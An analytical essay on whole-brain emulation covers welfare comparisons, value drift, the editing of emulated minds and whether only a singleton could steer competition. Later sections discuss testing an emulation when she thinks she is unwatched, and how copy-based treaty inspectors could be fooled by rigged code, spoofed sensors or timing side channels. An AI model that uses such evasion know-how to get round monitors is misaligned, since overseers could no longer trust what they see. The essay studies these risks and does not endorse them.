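Suppose we could measure welfare on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. One possible future contains 10 billion people, each at 80. Another contains a trillion emulations, each at 2, whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers have proposed several ways to compare such populations.

On the total view, one adds up everyone's welfare, and the larger sum is better. On the average view, one divides that sum by the number of people. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive level, c. With n people who each have welfare w, the value is

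V = n × (w − c).

If c is 3, the results are as follows:

| View | 10 billion at 80 | 1 trillion at 2 | Both populations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.8 trillion | 2 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Average | 80 | 2 | about 2.8 |
| Critical level of 3 | 0.77 trillion | −1 trillion | −0.23 trillion |

The emulations' world is two and a half times as good on the total view, far worse on the average view, and worse than an empty world on the critical-level view. With these populations, the ranking changes when the critical level exceeds about 1.2.

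The last column is closer to the scenario Hanson has in mind, because he thinks of emulations as an addition to the humans who would exist anyway. In that column, no human is worse off than before, and every emulation has a life slightly good for her. Yet on the average and critical-level views, adding the emulations makes the world worse.

Each view has consequences that are hard to accept. The total view implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. The average view implies that it is bad to create a person with welfare of 79 in a world where everyone else is at 80. A critical level of 3 avoids both results, but it makes adding one life of torture at −100 better than adding 200 lives at 2, because the life of torture counts as −103 and the 200 lives count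 as −200 in total.

Modest changes in the emulations' welfare could matter as much as the choice of view. If their welfare were 0.7 instead of 2, the total view would also favour the 10 billion humans. A small share of very bad lives could also cancel out a large majority that are only just good. If 2% of the trillion were stolen or abused copies at −100 and the rest were at 2, their combined welfare would be slightly below zero.

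Nobody knows how to place emulations on this scale precisely enough. The surveys of small-scale societies don't help much, because we can't tell from a satisfaction score of 6.8 out of 10 which score marks a life worth living.

Short-lived copies make it even harder to count lives. A critical-level view with the level set at 3 subtracts 3 from total welfare for each life. It subtracts 3 in all if 10,000 one-hour copies are episodes in one person's life, but 30,000 if each copy is a separate person. So a regulator who accepted this view would have to decide whether each copy was a separate person before she could judge whether an economy of short-lived copies was good.

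### Failed and early emulations

The emulations with the worst lives might never do any work. Hanson expected most of the models preceding a successful emulation to go mad, and researchers would have to run some of them to find out what was wrong. Researchers would also emulate animals first. Bourget and Chalmers found that 89% of philosophers thought some cats were conscious, 65% thought so of fish, 35% of flies and 24% of worms. These figures concern living animals, but they suggest that emulations could have bad lives well before anyone emulates a human.

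Sandberg's *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) proposes that researchers assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, a laboratory that would give a mouse painkillers before an operation should do the equivalent for an emulated mouse. This should often be easier than with a real mouse, because software can block pain without side effects. Researchers may not follow the rule in practice. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 study in which researchers used a supercomputer to simulate brain networks in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions have no limitations.

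Bradley and Saad use the story of Emma to show what could happen with humans. In 2080, a company builds her from the scans of thousands of volunteers. She isn't a copy of any one of them, and at first her mind barely works. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis. After about a million more, she can think coherently.

The company then tests whether she is safe. It lets her believe that she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It trains her out of unwanted thoughts by making her anxious or afraid whenever she has them, and exposes her to betrayal and bereavement to see whether she stays loyal. This stage lasts about 10 million years for her and just under two years for the company. Testing groups of copies adds another 10 billion years of experience before the company sells her to the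 public.

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment, including the infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, exploitation and the destruction of many earlier Emmas. They argue that the company can hardly claim to have destroyed these Emmas in self-defence, since many were too confused to threaten anyone and the company chose to create the danger. If the company claimed instead that the earlier Emmas were better off not continuing, it would concede that it had treated them terribly.

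Bradley and Saad don't present Emma as a typical case, and the years are invented. Averaging thousands of brains also seems an especially bad way to begin. A careful scan of one person might produce a working mind much sooner, and researchers could stop a distressed emulation within moments if they knew what distress looked like in her brain. But the pressures in the story are realistic. Developers would want to test how an emulation behaves when she thinks nobody is watching, and restarting her from a saved state would be the cheapest way to do it.

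On the total view, the good in other lives could far outweigh even Emma's ordeal. Ten billion years is 125 million lifetimes of 80 years. At −100 each, they would subtract 12.5 billion from the 2 trillion that a trillion modest lives would add, or less than 1%. Many people would reject that calculation because the minds who suffered would not be the ones who benefited, and had not agreed to suffer.

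Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such minds until they have resolved these ethical problems. This conflicts with Hanson's view that delay would make the transition more sudden and more unequal. For now, researchers could largely satisfy both views, because Hanson's priority is better models of brain cells, and much of that work requires recordings from small pieces of tissue, not an emulation of a whole human brain.

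## Whether emulations would keep human minds and values

An emulation would start with the same values as the person it was copied from. A population of emulations could still move away from human values in four ways: researchers might scan unusual people, some people's copies might multiply faster than others', employers might edit minds, and very long lives might change even unedited minds. Choosing whom to scan sets the initial range of values, competition between copies selects from within that range, and only editing and experience can extend it.

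### The people at the start

Choosing extreme people to emulate can change a population's values a great deal without making anyone in it less human. Suppose willingness to live for work varies among people much as height does. The most willing of 1,000 randomly chosen people would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the most willing of a million about 4.9. If employers copied only the person chosen from a million, most of us would find the workforce odd, but every member would still remember a childhood and have opinions about her family.

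This assumes that the emulation has the person's values. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the preservation of personality outside the scope of their technical survey, so a project could meet their definition of an emulation without showing that its subject still cared about the same things. Hanson expects large errors to cause madness, which would be obvious, but a small error might go unnoticed. For example, an emulation who felt slightly less attached to her children would draft contracts as well as before, so her employer would have no reason to correct the fault.

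### Which copies multiply

Suppose one copy family doubles every 30 days and another every 33. After t days, the ratio of the faster family to the slower one has grown by a factor of

2^(t/30) / 2^(t/33) = 2^(t/330),

so the ratio doubles every 330 days. A family that starts with 1% of the population is outnumbered 99 to 1 and needs about 6.6 of these doublings to reach half. That takes about six years, and reaching 99% takes another six.

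| Faster family doubles every | Slower family doubles every | Time for the faster family to grow from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 days | 13 months |
| 30 days | 33 days | 6 years |
| 30 days | 30.3 days | 55 years |
| 18 months | 19.8 months | 109 years |

Growth alone would therefore select quite slowly relative to the length of the emulation era. Hanson thinks the era might last only a year or two, and in two years a family with the 10% advantage would grow from 1% to between 4% and 5%.

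A family can grow much faster by taking over its rivals' hardware, as Shulman expects when wages are close to subsistence. If a tenth of all hardware leases expired each week and the family won them all, its share would rise from 1% to just over half in seven weeks.

Several things could slow selection down. It acts only on differences, so it would be slow if employers had already chosen a thousand similar workaholics. Replacing workers also costs money. If a new emulation saves her employer 10 cents an hour but needs $1,000 worth of time to learn the files and get to know her colleagues, she must stay for 10,000 hours before the savings cover that cost. A legal cap on each family's size would also help, though it would preserve a variety of people more reliably than a variety of values. If no family could exceed 1% of the population, there would always be at least 100 families, but all of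 them might be workaholics.

Other features of the economy would speed up selection. A copy starts with all of its original's values, whereas the child of parents who live for their work may not share that devotion, partly because children pick up ideas from friends and teachers. Hanson therefore expects outside ideas to interfere less with selection among emulations than among biological humans. Lenders could also try to identify likely winners in advance. In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted at Econlib, Hanson says an emulation economy would replace inefficient arrangements more aggressively and easily than ours does, and even Caplan finds this reasonable.

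Hanson expects selection to favour whatever brings a family the highest long-term return, including leisure if leisure pays. A family that copied itself simply because it liked company would be numerous for a while, but would become poor and lose ground to families that invested better. Selection would also favour caution about ruin. Suppose a family repeatedly staked everything on a bet with an even chance of tripling its wealth or losing it all. Each bet would be profitable on average, but the family would have less than one chance in a thousand of surviving ten of them.

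Hanson thinks the wish for children may be the hardest value to change. Early emulation technology could not create a baby's brain or model how one develops, and even later a child would usually be a poor investment compared with another trained adult. Selection would favour people who least minded not having children, and such people already exist and are not considered inhuman.

Once copies of the most extreme people had filled the market, selection would need new differences to go any further. Hanson wrote in 1994 that values could then change only as fast as people drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. He thought that members of a family of a million copies would try hard to differ from one another. This would supply some variety, but editing the emulations could supply far more.

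### Tangled code or separate parts

Hanson expects little useful editing of emulated minds at first, because emulating a brain takes little understanding of how it works. He notes that evolution also mostly left old brain systems alone and added new ones around them. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, by contrast, requires that an emulation be able to detach some of its mental faculties.

Hanson and Rafal Smigrodzki argued on a mailing list about how hard it would be to edit an emulated brain. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compared the task to receiving dozens of old financial programs as "object code", the bare machine instructions without the programmers' notes, and having to work out a clean general version. Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and build themselves from a fairly small number of principles, so an editor would need to learn only those. He cited devices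 that read a few hundred electrodes in the brain and move a limb, bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. He thought an emulation could keep its important memories and attitudes and discard the rest.

Hanson answered that one such device doesn't show that brains are more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knows whether all their parts use the same "language". Programmers often try to reorganise ageing software, with only limited success.

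Recent recordings from mice give Hanson some support. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) trained 139 mice to turn a wheel that moved an image to the centre of a screen. Across 12 laboratories, they recorded from more than 600,000 neurons or small clusters of neurons in 279 brain areas. Signals about the image appeared in a limited set of areas, while signals related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere and responses to the reward were also widespread.

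The image appeared on one side 80% of the time for a stretch of trials, and then the favoured side switched. The mice learned to expect this, and chose correctly 59% of the time even when there was no image. A companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, found that at least 20% to 30% of brain regions carried this expectation, from early visual areas to areas that control movement. A mouse's expectations therefore could not be detached and rented out by cutting out a single region.

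Although activity is widespread, brain areas still differ. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, analysed more than 50,000 neurons and found stronger movement signals in areas closer to the muscles. Activity in an area also doesn't show that the task depends on it. Meshulam and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers silenced areas that seemed to be involved and the animals behaved much as before. An emulation might therefore be able to do her job without some parts of her brain, which could save her employer hardware even if nobody could rent those parts out.

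Brain models don't settle the matter either. Modellers have simulated a piece of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 50,000 neurons. This shows that they can simulate part of a brain on its own, but not that the part could be swapped for another in a mouse. No existing model meets Asimov Press's minimum for a viable emulation, which includes hormones and wiring that changes with experience. Hormones would give an editor coarse control because they affect many parts of the brain at once. Changing their simulated level could alter mood or appetite without any map of separate faculties.

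The evidence is therefore closer to Hanson's view on whether mental faculties can be detached, and to Alexander's on whether attention and desire can be crudely adjusted. But it comes from mice doing one simple task, and nobody has tested whether something like a person's sense of fairness has a specific location in the brain.

The experiments on copies that Alexander described might also remove the ignorance that Hanson's forecast depends on, so "at first" could mean a short time. Suppose researchers divided an emulated brain into 300 regions, about as many as anatomists identify in a mouse, and disabled each of the 44,850 possible pairs in a separate copy. If they watched each copy for a week of its own time, at 1,000 times human speed, one machine would need about ten minutes per pair. A hundred machines would finish in just over three days. The experiments would damage tens of thousands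 of minds, and laws might forbid them.

### A world without conscious minds

If people editing emulations could remove parts of a mind to save money, they might remove consciousness, and the economy could become what Bostrom called a "Disneyland without children". In 2017 the blogger Peter McCluskey argued that this danger is less urgent than it sounds. He asked how a population might lose whatever feature people care about, such as consciousness or fun.

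If X disappeared in a single identifiable step, people who valued it could refuse to take that step. Some might stop caring about X as soon as it conflicted with their other goals. McCluskey compares them to people who worry that cameras steal their souls until they have a use for a camera, and he thinks this inconsistency shows that X never mattered much to them. If scanning itself destroyed X, copies without it would multiply too fast for people to respond at leisure, but he expects the first emulations to have X. He expects later alterations to make emulations only slightly more efficient, which would leave fast emulations plenty of time to react.

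He is right that emulations would have time to notice a rival and argue about what to do. In the example of the expiring leases, an altered family took over half the market in seven weeks, but emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those weeks as about 134 years.

The comparison with cameras is weaker, because someone who makes an altered copy keeps her own consciousness and decides that the copy will have none. Her choice shows how much she cares about the copy's experience, but it is weak evidence about whether that experience matters.

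Emulations would also need to know which edits to a mind affect consciousness. Even if a faithful emulation is conscious, an edit that saves processing changes the mind's organisation, and the altered copy might not be conscious. If the editors left its speech alone, the copy might go on describing feelings whether or not it had any.

McCluskey concedes that gradual loss is harder to handle. A person who gives up a millionth of what she cares about and doubles the rest has made a good trade, and she could make it again the next day. In an emulation economy, many such changes could also spread at the same time. A thousand edits that each raised efficiency by 0.01% would together raise it by about 10%, though no single edit would alarm anyone. His reply is a good answer to the worry about a sudden takeover by mindless workers, but a long series of small improvements could still produce the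 world Bostrom fears.

### What long lives do to people

Emulations might change even if nobody edited them. In Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, a meta-analysis combines eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. It estimates how the average level of five broad traits changes between the ages of 15 and 90:

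| Trait | Change from 15 to 90, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 |
| Openness | −0.54 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 |

Extraversion falls enough that the average 90-year-old is less extraverted than roughly 78% of 15-year-olds. The surveys also measured how important religion was to people, which is closer to a value than to a trait. The importance of religion rose by 0.35 standard deviations over the lifespan, and its year-to-year changes added up to the smallest total among the 32 measures.

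In a separate survey of 887 Americans by Wright and colleagues, respondents expected the five traits to change less than almost anything else about a person. If emulations also underestimated how much these traits change, they would be too confident in their promises about how their copies would behave centuries later.

These averages describe how people change in general. Psychologists also measure whether individuals keep their rank relative to others, such as whether the most conscientious people at 30 are still the most conscientious at 60. A copy family could change in both ways, with a shared trend moving all the copies in the same direction and individual changes making them less alike.

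Roberts and DelVecchio (*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, 2000) found that the correlation between personality measurements taken about seven years apart rose from 0.64 at age 30 to about 0.74 between 50 and 70, which suggested that personality keeps becoming more stable through middle age. A newer meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), examined this question with data from 178,503 participants and found little evidence that personality becomes more stable after 25.

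Correlations are lower over longer periods. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, cite a study of Harvard graduates in which three traits measured at about 22 and 67 correlated at only 0.19 to 0.38. They also traced 174 Scots whose teachers had rated them at 14, and simple correlations with ratings at 77 showed no significant stability. These correlations were low partly because teachers made the early ratings, while the participants and their friends made the later ones. Using a model that allowed for this difference, they found lasting stability in one characteristic, steadiness of mood.

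Values may be somewhat steadier than personality, as Jin (2010) concluded from an older set of studies in *Stability and change in values*. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies and found a small average change of about a third of a standard deviation. Tradition, conformity and security changed most, by 0.94 after war or terrorism (only three samples) and 0.79 after regional economic upheaval (only two). Even opposed groups of values all show positive changes, so the figures probably measure the size of each shift and not its direction. In that case, chance variation alone would push the average above zero. Still, an emulation economy would be an economic upheaval, so the studies give no reason to expect unusual stability.

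None of this evidence extends beyond a human lifetime. Even the curve from age 15 to 90 combines shorter records from people of different ages, because no survey followed anyone for 75 years. The main data cover 1984 to 2024, and an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 40 years in about 15 days.

Extending the trend to later centuries would be guesswork. If the correlation with a person's original traits fell by 2% a year, it would be about 0.4 after 45 years and practically zero after 500. But if something lasting in each person keeps pulling her traits back toward a personal baseline, the correlation might also be 0.4 after 45 years and then level off at 0.3. Studies of human lifetimes can hardly distinguish these two patterns, but only the second would leave a recognisable person after 500 years.

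Emulations would also differ from the people in the surveys. Health problems that limit daily life rose by two standard deviations between ages 15 and 90, and some of the fall in extraversion may come from illness, which emulations could avoid. But Hanson suggested that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, emulations might go mad in some unknown way or lose the ability to learn. Employers would then train only from states saved before some critical age. This would unintentionally limit drift, because each new copy would start from a worker's younger self, without the changes of her later centuries.

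### Resetting and its cost

An operator could also deliberately reset emulations, as Shulman's superorganisms would, so that changes didn't accumulate across restarts. Changes don't accumulate across short-lived copies either, so in Hanson's forecast most drift would occur in the minority of emulations who keep running and serve as the source of new copies.

The cost is that a restarted emulation has forgotten everything since the save. She has to catch up, and catching up is itself an experience that may change her. Suppose her values stay reliable for V years of experience, and one year of study covers k years of history. If operators restart her t years after the save, she has

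V − t/k

years left for useful work. With V = 5 and k = 10, she could work for five years at first, for two and a half years when the save was 25 years old, and not at all when it was 50 years old. In a society running at 1,000 times human speed, 50 years would pass in 18 days.

In jobs that depend on knowing recent history, operators would have to save a new state from time to time, and each new state would include whatever drift had occurred since the last one. Under Bostrom's safety pact, a trusted earlier copy could examine the changes before anyone adopted them. But the earlier copy wouldn't know what the later one had learned, and might mistake a well-reasoned change for corruption.

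Applying such controls to everybody would be worse. Bostrom thinks that preventing every dangerous change might require forbidding experiments, enhancement and new ways of organising society. He calls the result a "fossilized world" and considers it undesirable in its own right.

### Human minds and endorsed values

Keeping human psychology and keeping good values are different aims. On Hanson's account, foragers, farmers and factory workers had very different values, though their brains can't have differed much. An economy of perfectly faithful emulations could therefore end up with values that most people today would reject. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson grants that the most competitive minds of the emulation era would not be exactly like present ones, and values could change much more than the way minds work.

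An edited mind might be less human but closer to what people would want after careful thought. Many people would gladly lose their capacity for spite, and resetting an emulation to a saved copy would preserve it. If operators in 1750 had saved an emulation of a kind and capable man who thought slavery natural, every restarted copy would have thought so too. If a copy had begun to doubt it, a safety pact against changes in values might have reversed the change.

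Saved states could help separate reflection from drift. Researchers could start 100 copies of a person from the same state and give them all the same evidence and arguments, but in different orders and from different advocates. If nearly all the copies reached the same new view, that view probably wouldn't depend much on who had spoken first. The change would look more like persuasion if the copies' views varied with the first speaker. Copies of one person share her blind spots, though, so agreement among copies of people who had disagreed at the start would be stronger evidence of reflection.

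## Whether steering would need global control

Any government could limit copying or subsidise eudaemonic minds within its own borders. Bostrom argues that it couldn't keep this up while it had rivals, because a power that spends resources on play and friendship grows more slowly than one that doesn't. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, worries about the same process but lists two alternatives to a world government. Many powers might agree to restrain themselves, or defence might become so much easier than attack that a country could ignore its competitors.

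### Selection between countries

Bostrom considers two ways a government could keep eudaemonic agents in existence. It could prevent their competitors from arising, or change the rules so that eudaemonic agents do well. Prevention alone can't be enough, because some of those competitors would be copies of people alive today, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way for such people to disappear from the population.

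So the rules would have to change. He doesn't regard this as helping the unfit, since laws and customs always help decide who prospers. A government would need to restrain only those competitors that reduced the resources available to eudaemonic agents, and wouldn't have to favour those agents everywhere.

But such rules lower output. If a neighbouring country has no such rules and grows faster, the competition that the government has restrained among its residents returns as competition between countries. Eventually the protective country becomes unimportant, disappears or repeals its rules. Its leaders might repeal them much earlier if they foresaw this.

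Suppose two countries start out equal, one diverts a tenth of its investment to eudaemonic activities, and growth is proportional to investment. The other will be ten times as rich once its economy has doubled about 33 times. That takes less than three years if it doubles every month, and about 50 years if it doubles every 18 months. In 50 years, the two governments could negotiate a treaty, or the faster-growing country could change its policy.

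A singleton has no outside rivals, so it could give up some output without falling behind anyone. It would still have to prevent challenges from within, perhaps with the taxes and bans that Bostrom proposes. Bostrom thinks it could otherwise leave its inhabitants largely alone. It could even allow risky experiments, because it would keep the power to step in later.

If people settle other stars, a government can't police them from many light years away. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on, with stricter checks as technology improves. If the chance of a defection were 1% in the first generation of colonists and halved in each later one, the total risk would never exceed 2%. If it stayed at 1%, the total would pass 60% within 100 generations. A singleton could also postpone settlement until it knew how to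 instill this desire.

### What the argument depends on

Bostrom's conclusion follows only if protecting eudaemonic agents slows a country's growth, if the country loses something important by growing more slowly, and if rival powers can't agree to stop competing.

Spending on eudaemonic activities doesn't slow growth if the money would otherwise have gone on something equally unproductive. Two countries might each consume half their output, one on concerts for its emulations and the other on palaces for its rulers. The concerts would put the first country at a disadvantage only against a rival that invested that share of its output instead. Among a million copy families, some will almost certainly do so, but among ten great powers there may be none that does. Protecting eudaemonic activities would also slow growth less if Hanson is right that friendship and daydreaming make people better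 at their jobs.

A country that falls behind economically can still control its own affairs. Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence. A poor country with a good deterrent might keep its laws indefinitely. Bostrom could reply that its rivals would still take the resources that nobody yet owns, which he would consider a disaster. His argument for a singleton is therefore stronger when applied to the rest of the galaxy than when applied to protecting emulations in a particular country.

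Bostrom defines a singleton broadly, so the assumption about agreement is less demanding than it looks. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code with provisions for its own enforcement. A treaty that permanently bound every major power would qualify. Much of what Assadi calls multilateral coordination is therefore a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and the two differ mainly over whether defence alone could be enough.

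Bostrom is agnostic about whether competition would eliminate eudaemonic agents, so his conclusion is conditional. He treats whether anyone should try to build a singleton now as a separate question.

### The spread of farming

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might turn out well. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections, doesn't make a future evolutionary, and neither does a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied.

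Assadi's main example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations, and they tended to win conflicts over land with them. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. Even if a band that preferred foraging refused to farm, it could not stop its neighbours from farming.

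The parallel with emulations is fairly close. An emulation could refuse to copy herself or to give up her leisure, but she could not make others refuse. Farming also shows that a future nobody chose need not be bad in the end. It eventually led to cities, writing and medicine, although these did not help the foragers who had lost their land.

One might object that modern countries often keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi mentions that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear is generally safer. He gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. One is Hanson's point that people may only temporarily have the wealth to afford inefficient choices. The other is that technology now changes too fast for the institutions best suited to any one stage to emerge through competition. If technology stopped changing, the most competitive practices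 would have time to take over and might then last indefinitely.

An emulation economy would speed up technological change, at least for a while, but competition would speed up too. So we can't tell whether its institutions would have time to settle.

### Three ways to escape competition

A world government with a monopoly on force could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted, though it might choose badly or not choose at all. Such a government might form gradually, as countries hand over power to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which now relies mostly on offering or withholding help. A new ideology might also unite the world. Assadi notes that someone in the year 600 trying to predict which state would rule the Middle East would probably have compared Persia with Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

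A world government could also come about by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi asks what would happen if a similar acceleration took a country from 15% to 95%. If other economies didn't grow, this would take just under seven doublings. The first country to run emulations could do it in seven months if its economy doubled monthly, or in about ten years if it doubled every 18 months. Very fast growth would make it easier for one country to conquer the rest, as well as making it harder for a country to protect its workers alone.

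**Strong multilateral coordination**

People sometimes restrain themselves without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Governments have similarly agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

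Coordination is harder when the parties know different things about their relative strength, or can't commit to keeping their promises. Two countries might agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war over disputed territory, and they could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the territory. The weaker country may still refuse, because its rival could use the new territory to demand the rest.

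One remedy Assadi considers is for each country to hand over a large deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. In an emulation economy, the deposit would have to grow with the economy. If output and wealth doubled every month, a fixed deposit that started as a tenth of a country's wealth would be about a forty-thousandth of it a year later, and few governments would fear losing that. Assadi also suggests that shared values would make agreements easier, and that values might converge if disagreements turned out to be mostly about facts.

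**Strong defensive advantage.** The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean could keep their way of life as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. A group of emulations might be as safe if attackers could not reach its hardware. Assadi mentions that the distances or physics of outer space might favour defenders. The group might first have to compete as hard as everyone else to win a territory, so it would need the patience to put off living as it wished and would have to keep its values intact while it competed.

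### How likely an unchosen future is

Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum probability. Let G stand for a world government, C for strong coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage. Then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C, given no G) × P(no D, given neither G nor C).

Assadi doesn't supply any numbers. If each of the three probabilities were 0.6, their product would be about 22%. It would be 73% if each were 0.9, and 0.8% if each were 0.2. To put the minimum below 1%, someone would need to be either almost certain that one condition fails or quite confident that all three do. Assadi thinks the evidence doesn't justify such confidence, and this seems right.

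The second and third probabilities are conditional. If no world government has formed, that may be because countries are bad at cooperating, which makes strong coordination less likely. Or it may be because attackers can't overcome defenders, which makes a defensive advantage more likely. Changing the three figures to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 for these reasons would leave the product at about 19%.

The inequality also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. It might not be, because competition could favour what people would have chosen anyway, or be too weak to matter for a very long time. If the chance of an evolutionary future in that case were 70%, the minimum would fall from 22% to 15%. The true probability could be higher than this minimum, since a world government might form and still let competition decide. Assadi adds that anyone who expects humanity to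 die out first, or to lose control to artificial intelligence, should reduce the figure.

These figures are probabilities of an unchosen, evolutionary future, not of Bostrom's disaster, because such a future may still contain conscious people who enjoy their lives. Assadi leaves open how good or bad it would be. If half of all evolutionary futures were as bad as Bostrom fears, a 22% chance of an evolutionary future would mean an 11% chance of his disaster.

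### Inspectors who forget

Shulman suggests that emulations could enforce treaties that human inspectors could not. In his example, two states distrust each other, and each staffs its government with copies from its own superorganism. Both want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither wants to admit the other's inspectors to its laboratories, since they would take its secrets home.

Shulman proposes inspection teams that include copies from both sides. The inspectors run inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code everyone can read. They all receive the same sensor data, and each can raise the alarm without the others' consent. They can send only short, public messages, which is meant to stop them from communicating in a secret code. Their operators regularly return them to their saved states, so they forget whatever they have seen. A country could let such a team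 observe and test all its residents without revealing anything except violations. Shulman thinks more and more superorganisms could join an arrangement like this until they formed a singleton.

The scheme needs less loyalty than his other proposals because only the inspectors have to accept being reset to an earlier state. It could therefore work even if Hanson is right that most of a large society would never act as a single unit.

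It depends heavily on the software, though. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote code for checking nuclear weapons before two countries dismantled them. The code had to look sound to expert readers but secretly accept fakes. The winner changed the number of bytes that the program compared, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead. If experts can overlook such a trick in a short program, they could overlook one in the far larger program that runs an inspector's mind.

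The host could also deceive the inspectors without altering their program. An emulation learns about its surroundings only through its sensors, so whoever controls the cameras could show it an empty laboratory. The inspectors would need to install and seal their own sensors, and they still couldn't inspect a computer that nobody had told them about.

Even very short messages can leak secrets through their timing. If an inspector reports "no violation" every hour but can choose the exact second, it has 3,600 options each time. Four such reports could give the position of a hidden base anywhere on Earth to within about ten metres. The reports would therefore have to go out at fixed times.

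An inspector who forgets each day's work would also miss gradual changes, such as a factory using slightly more electricity each week. The team could keep records, but it would have to keep those secret too. Even when an inspector raises the alarm, the treaty only works if the other parties are willing and able to punish the offender. If the economy doubled every month, an offender who could be stopped within a week would gain little from faster growth alone, but it might be impossible to stop one who used that week to build a decisive weapon.

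Most of these look like hard but solvable engineering problems. Because of them, though, the states would need to develop and test the inspection system together before either had much to hide.

### Computer security and the order of research

Emulations run on computers, so their defence depends largely on computer security. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time. If computing time were easy to steal, emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between states.

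Seizing computers would be much faster than building them. A group with 1% of the world's computers would need to double its hardware almost seven times to match the present total, and it would have to build factories and power stations to do so. If it could break into other people's machines, it might take most of them in a day and fill them with its own copies. A country that wanted to give its emulations a comfortable life would then be in danger however well it guarded its borders, and its inspectors would be no safer than its workers.

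Good security, by contrast, would help with two of Assadi's conditions, because a small country could defend its hardware and rival powers could trust a joint inspection program. Security research is therefore one of the few measures that would reduce the need for a world government without making one more likely.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. How much a delay matters depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget will run about 1,000 times as many emulations after a 20-year delay. If the price falls by 8% a year, it will run only about five times as many. Hanson also worried that delay would make the transition more sudden, but this argument is much weaker if prices fall at the slower rate.

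With less confidence, they suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If a full understanding includes models of brain cells, this is hard to reconcile with Hanson's advice that those models should not arrive last. He feared that few people would be able to take part. The variety of the first emulations would depend largely on how many scans exist when the models begin to work. A hundred thousand stored scans could produce a varied population, but a dozen would produce the handful of dominant copy families that worried him.

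### Tyranny and irreversible mistakes

Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton could increase the risk of an oppressive regime that is global and permanent. In "The Totalitarian Threat", which Assadi quotes, Caplan explains why such a regime might last. Its subjects and officials would have no outside world to compare it with. It could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation would also make it more stable, because a ruler who forbids all change doesn't have to work out which changes are dangerous.

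Emulation would remove some of the weaknesses that have brought down tyrants. A ruler who could restart from a saved state would not have to die and leave a succession struggle. The identical soldiers Shulman describes would also be unlikely to refuse an order that the original had been willing to obey.

One can use the earlier figures to compare this risk with the risk of doing nothing. If no world government forms, and the other two conditions each fail with probability 0.6, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 36%. If it is exactly 36%, and half of such futures are disasters, the chance of disaster is 18%. A world government that ended competition completely would then be worse than doing nothing if it had more than an 18% chance of becoming an equally bad permanent tyranny. Nobody can estimate either number well, but the calculation shows that the danger of competition isn't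 enough by itself to justify a world government.

A well-meaning singleton could also make mistakes that nobody would be left to correct. If it wrongly decided that short-lived copies feel nothing, employers everywhere could legally mistreat them, and no other country would exist to show that a different law worked better. Bostrom answers that a singleton need not forbid novelty. It could let regions try different rules, but it would have to stop the fastest-growing region from taking over the others, or competition would return within its own borders.

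In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), Hanson argues that today's policy-makers conform to worldwide opinion and test far too few alternatives. He adds that the few nations able to pursue a new technology set the first standards for regulating it. If that happened with emulation, the countries with the first working scanners might decide the legal status of copies for everyone else. He suspects that the values behind policy-makers' conformity would weaken in an emulation economy, which might lead to more policy experiments but also make global agreement harder.

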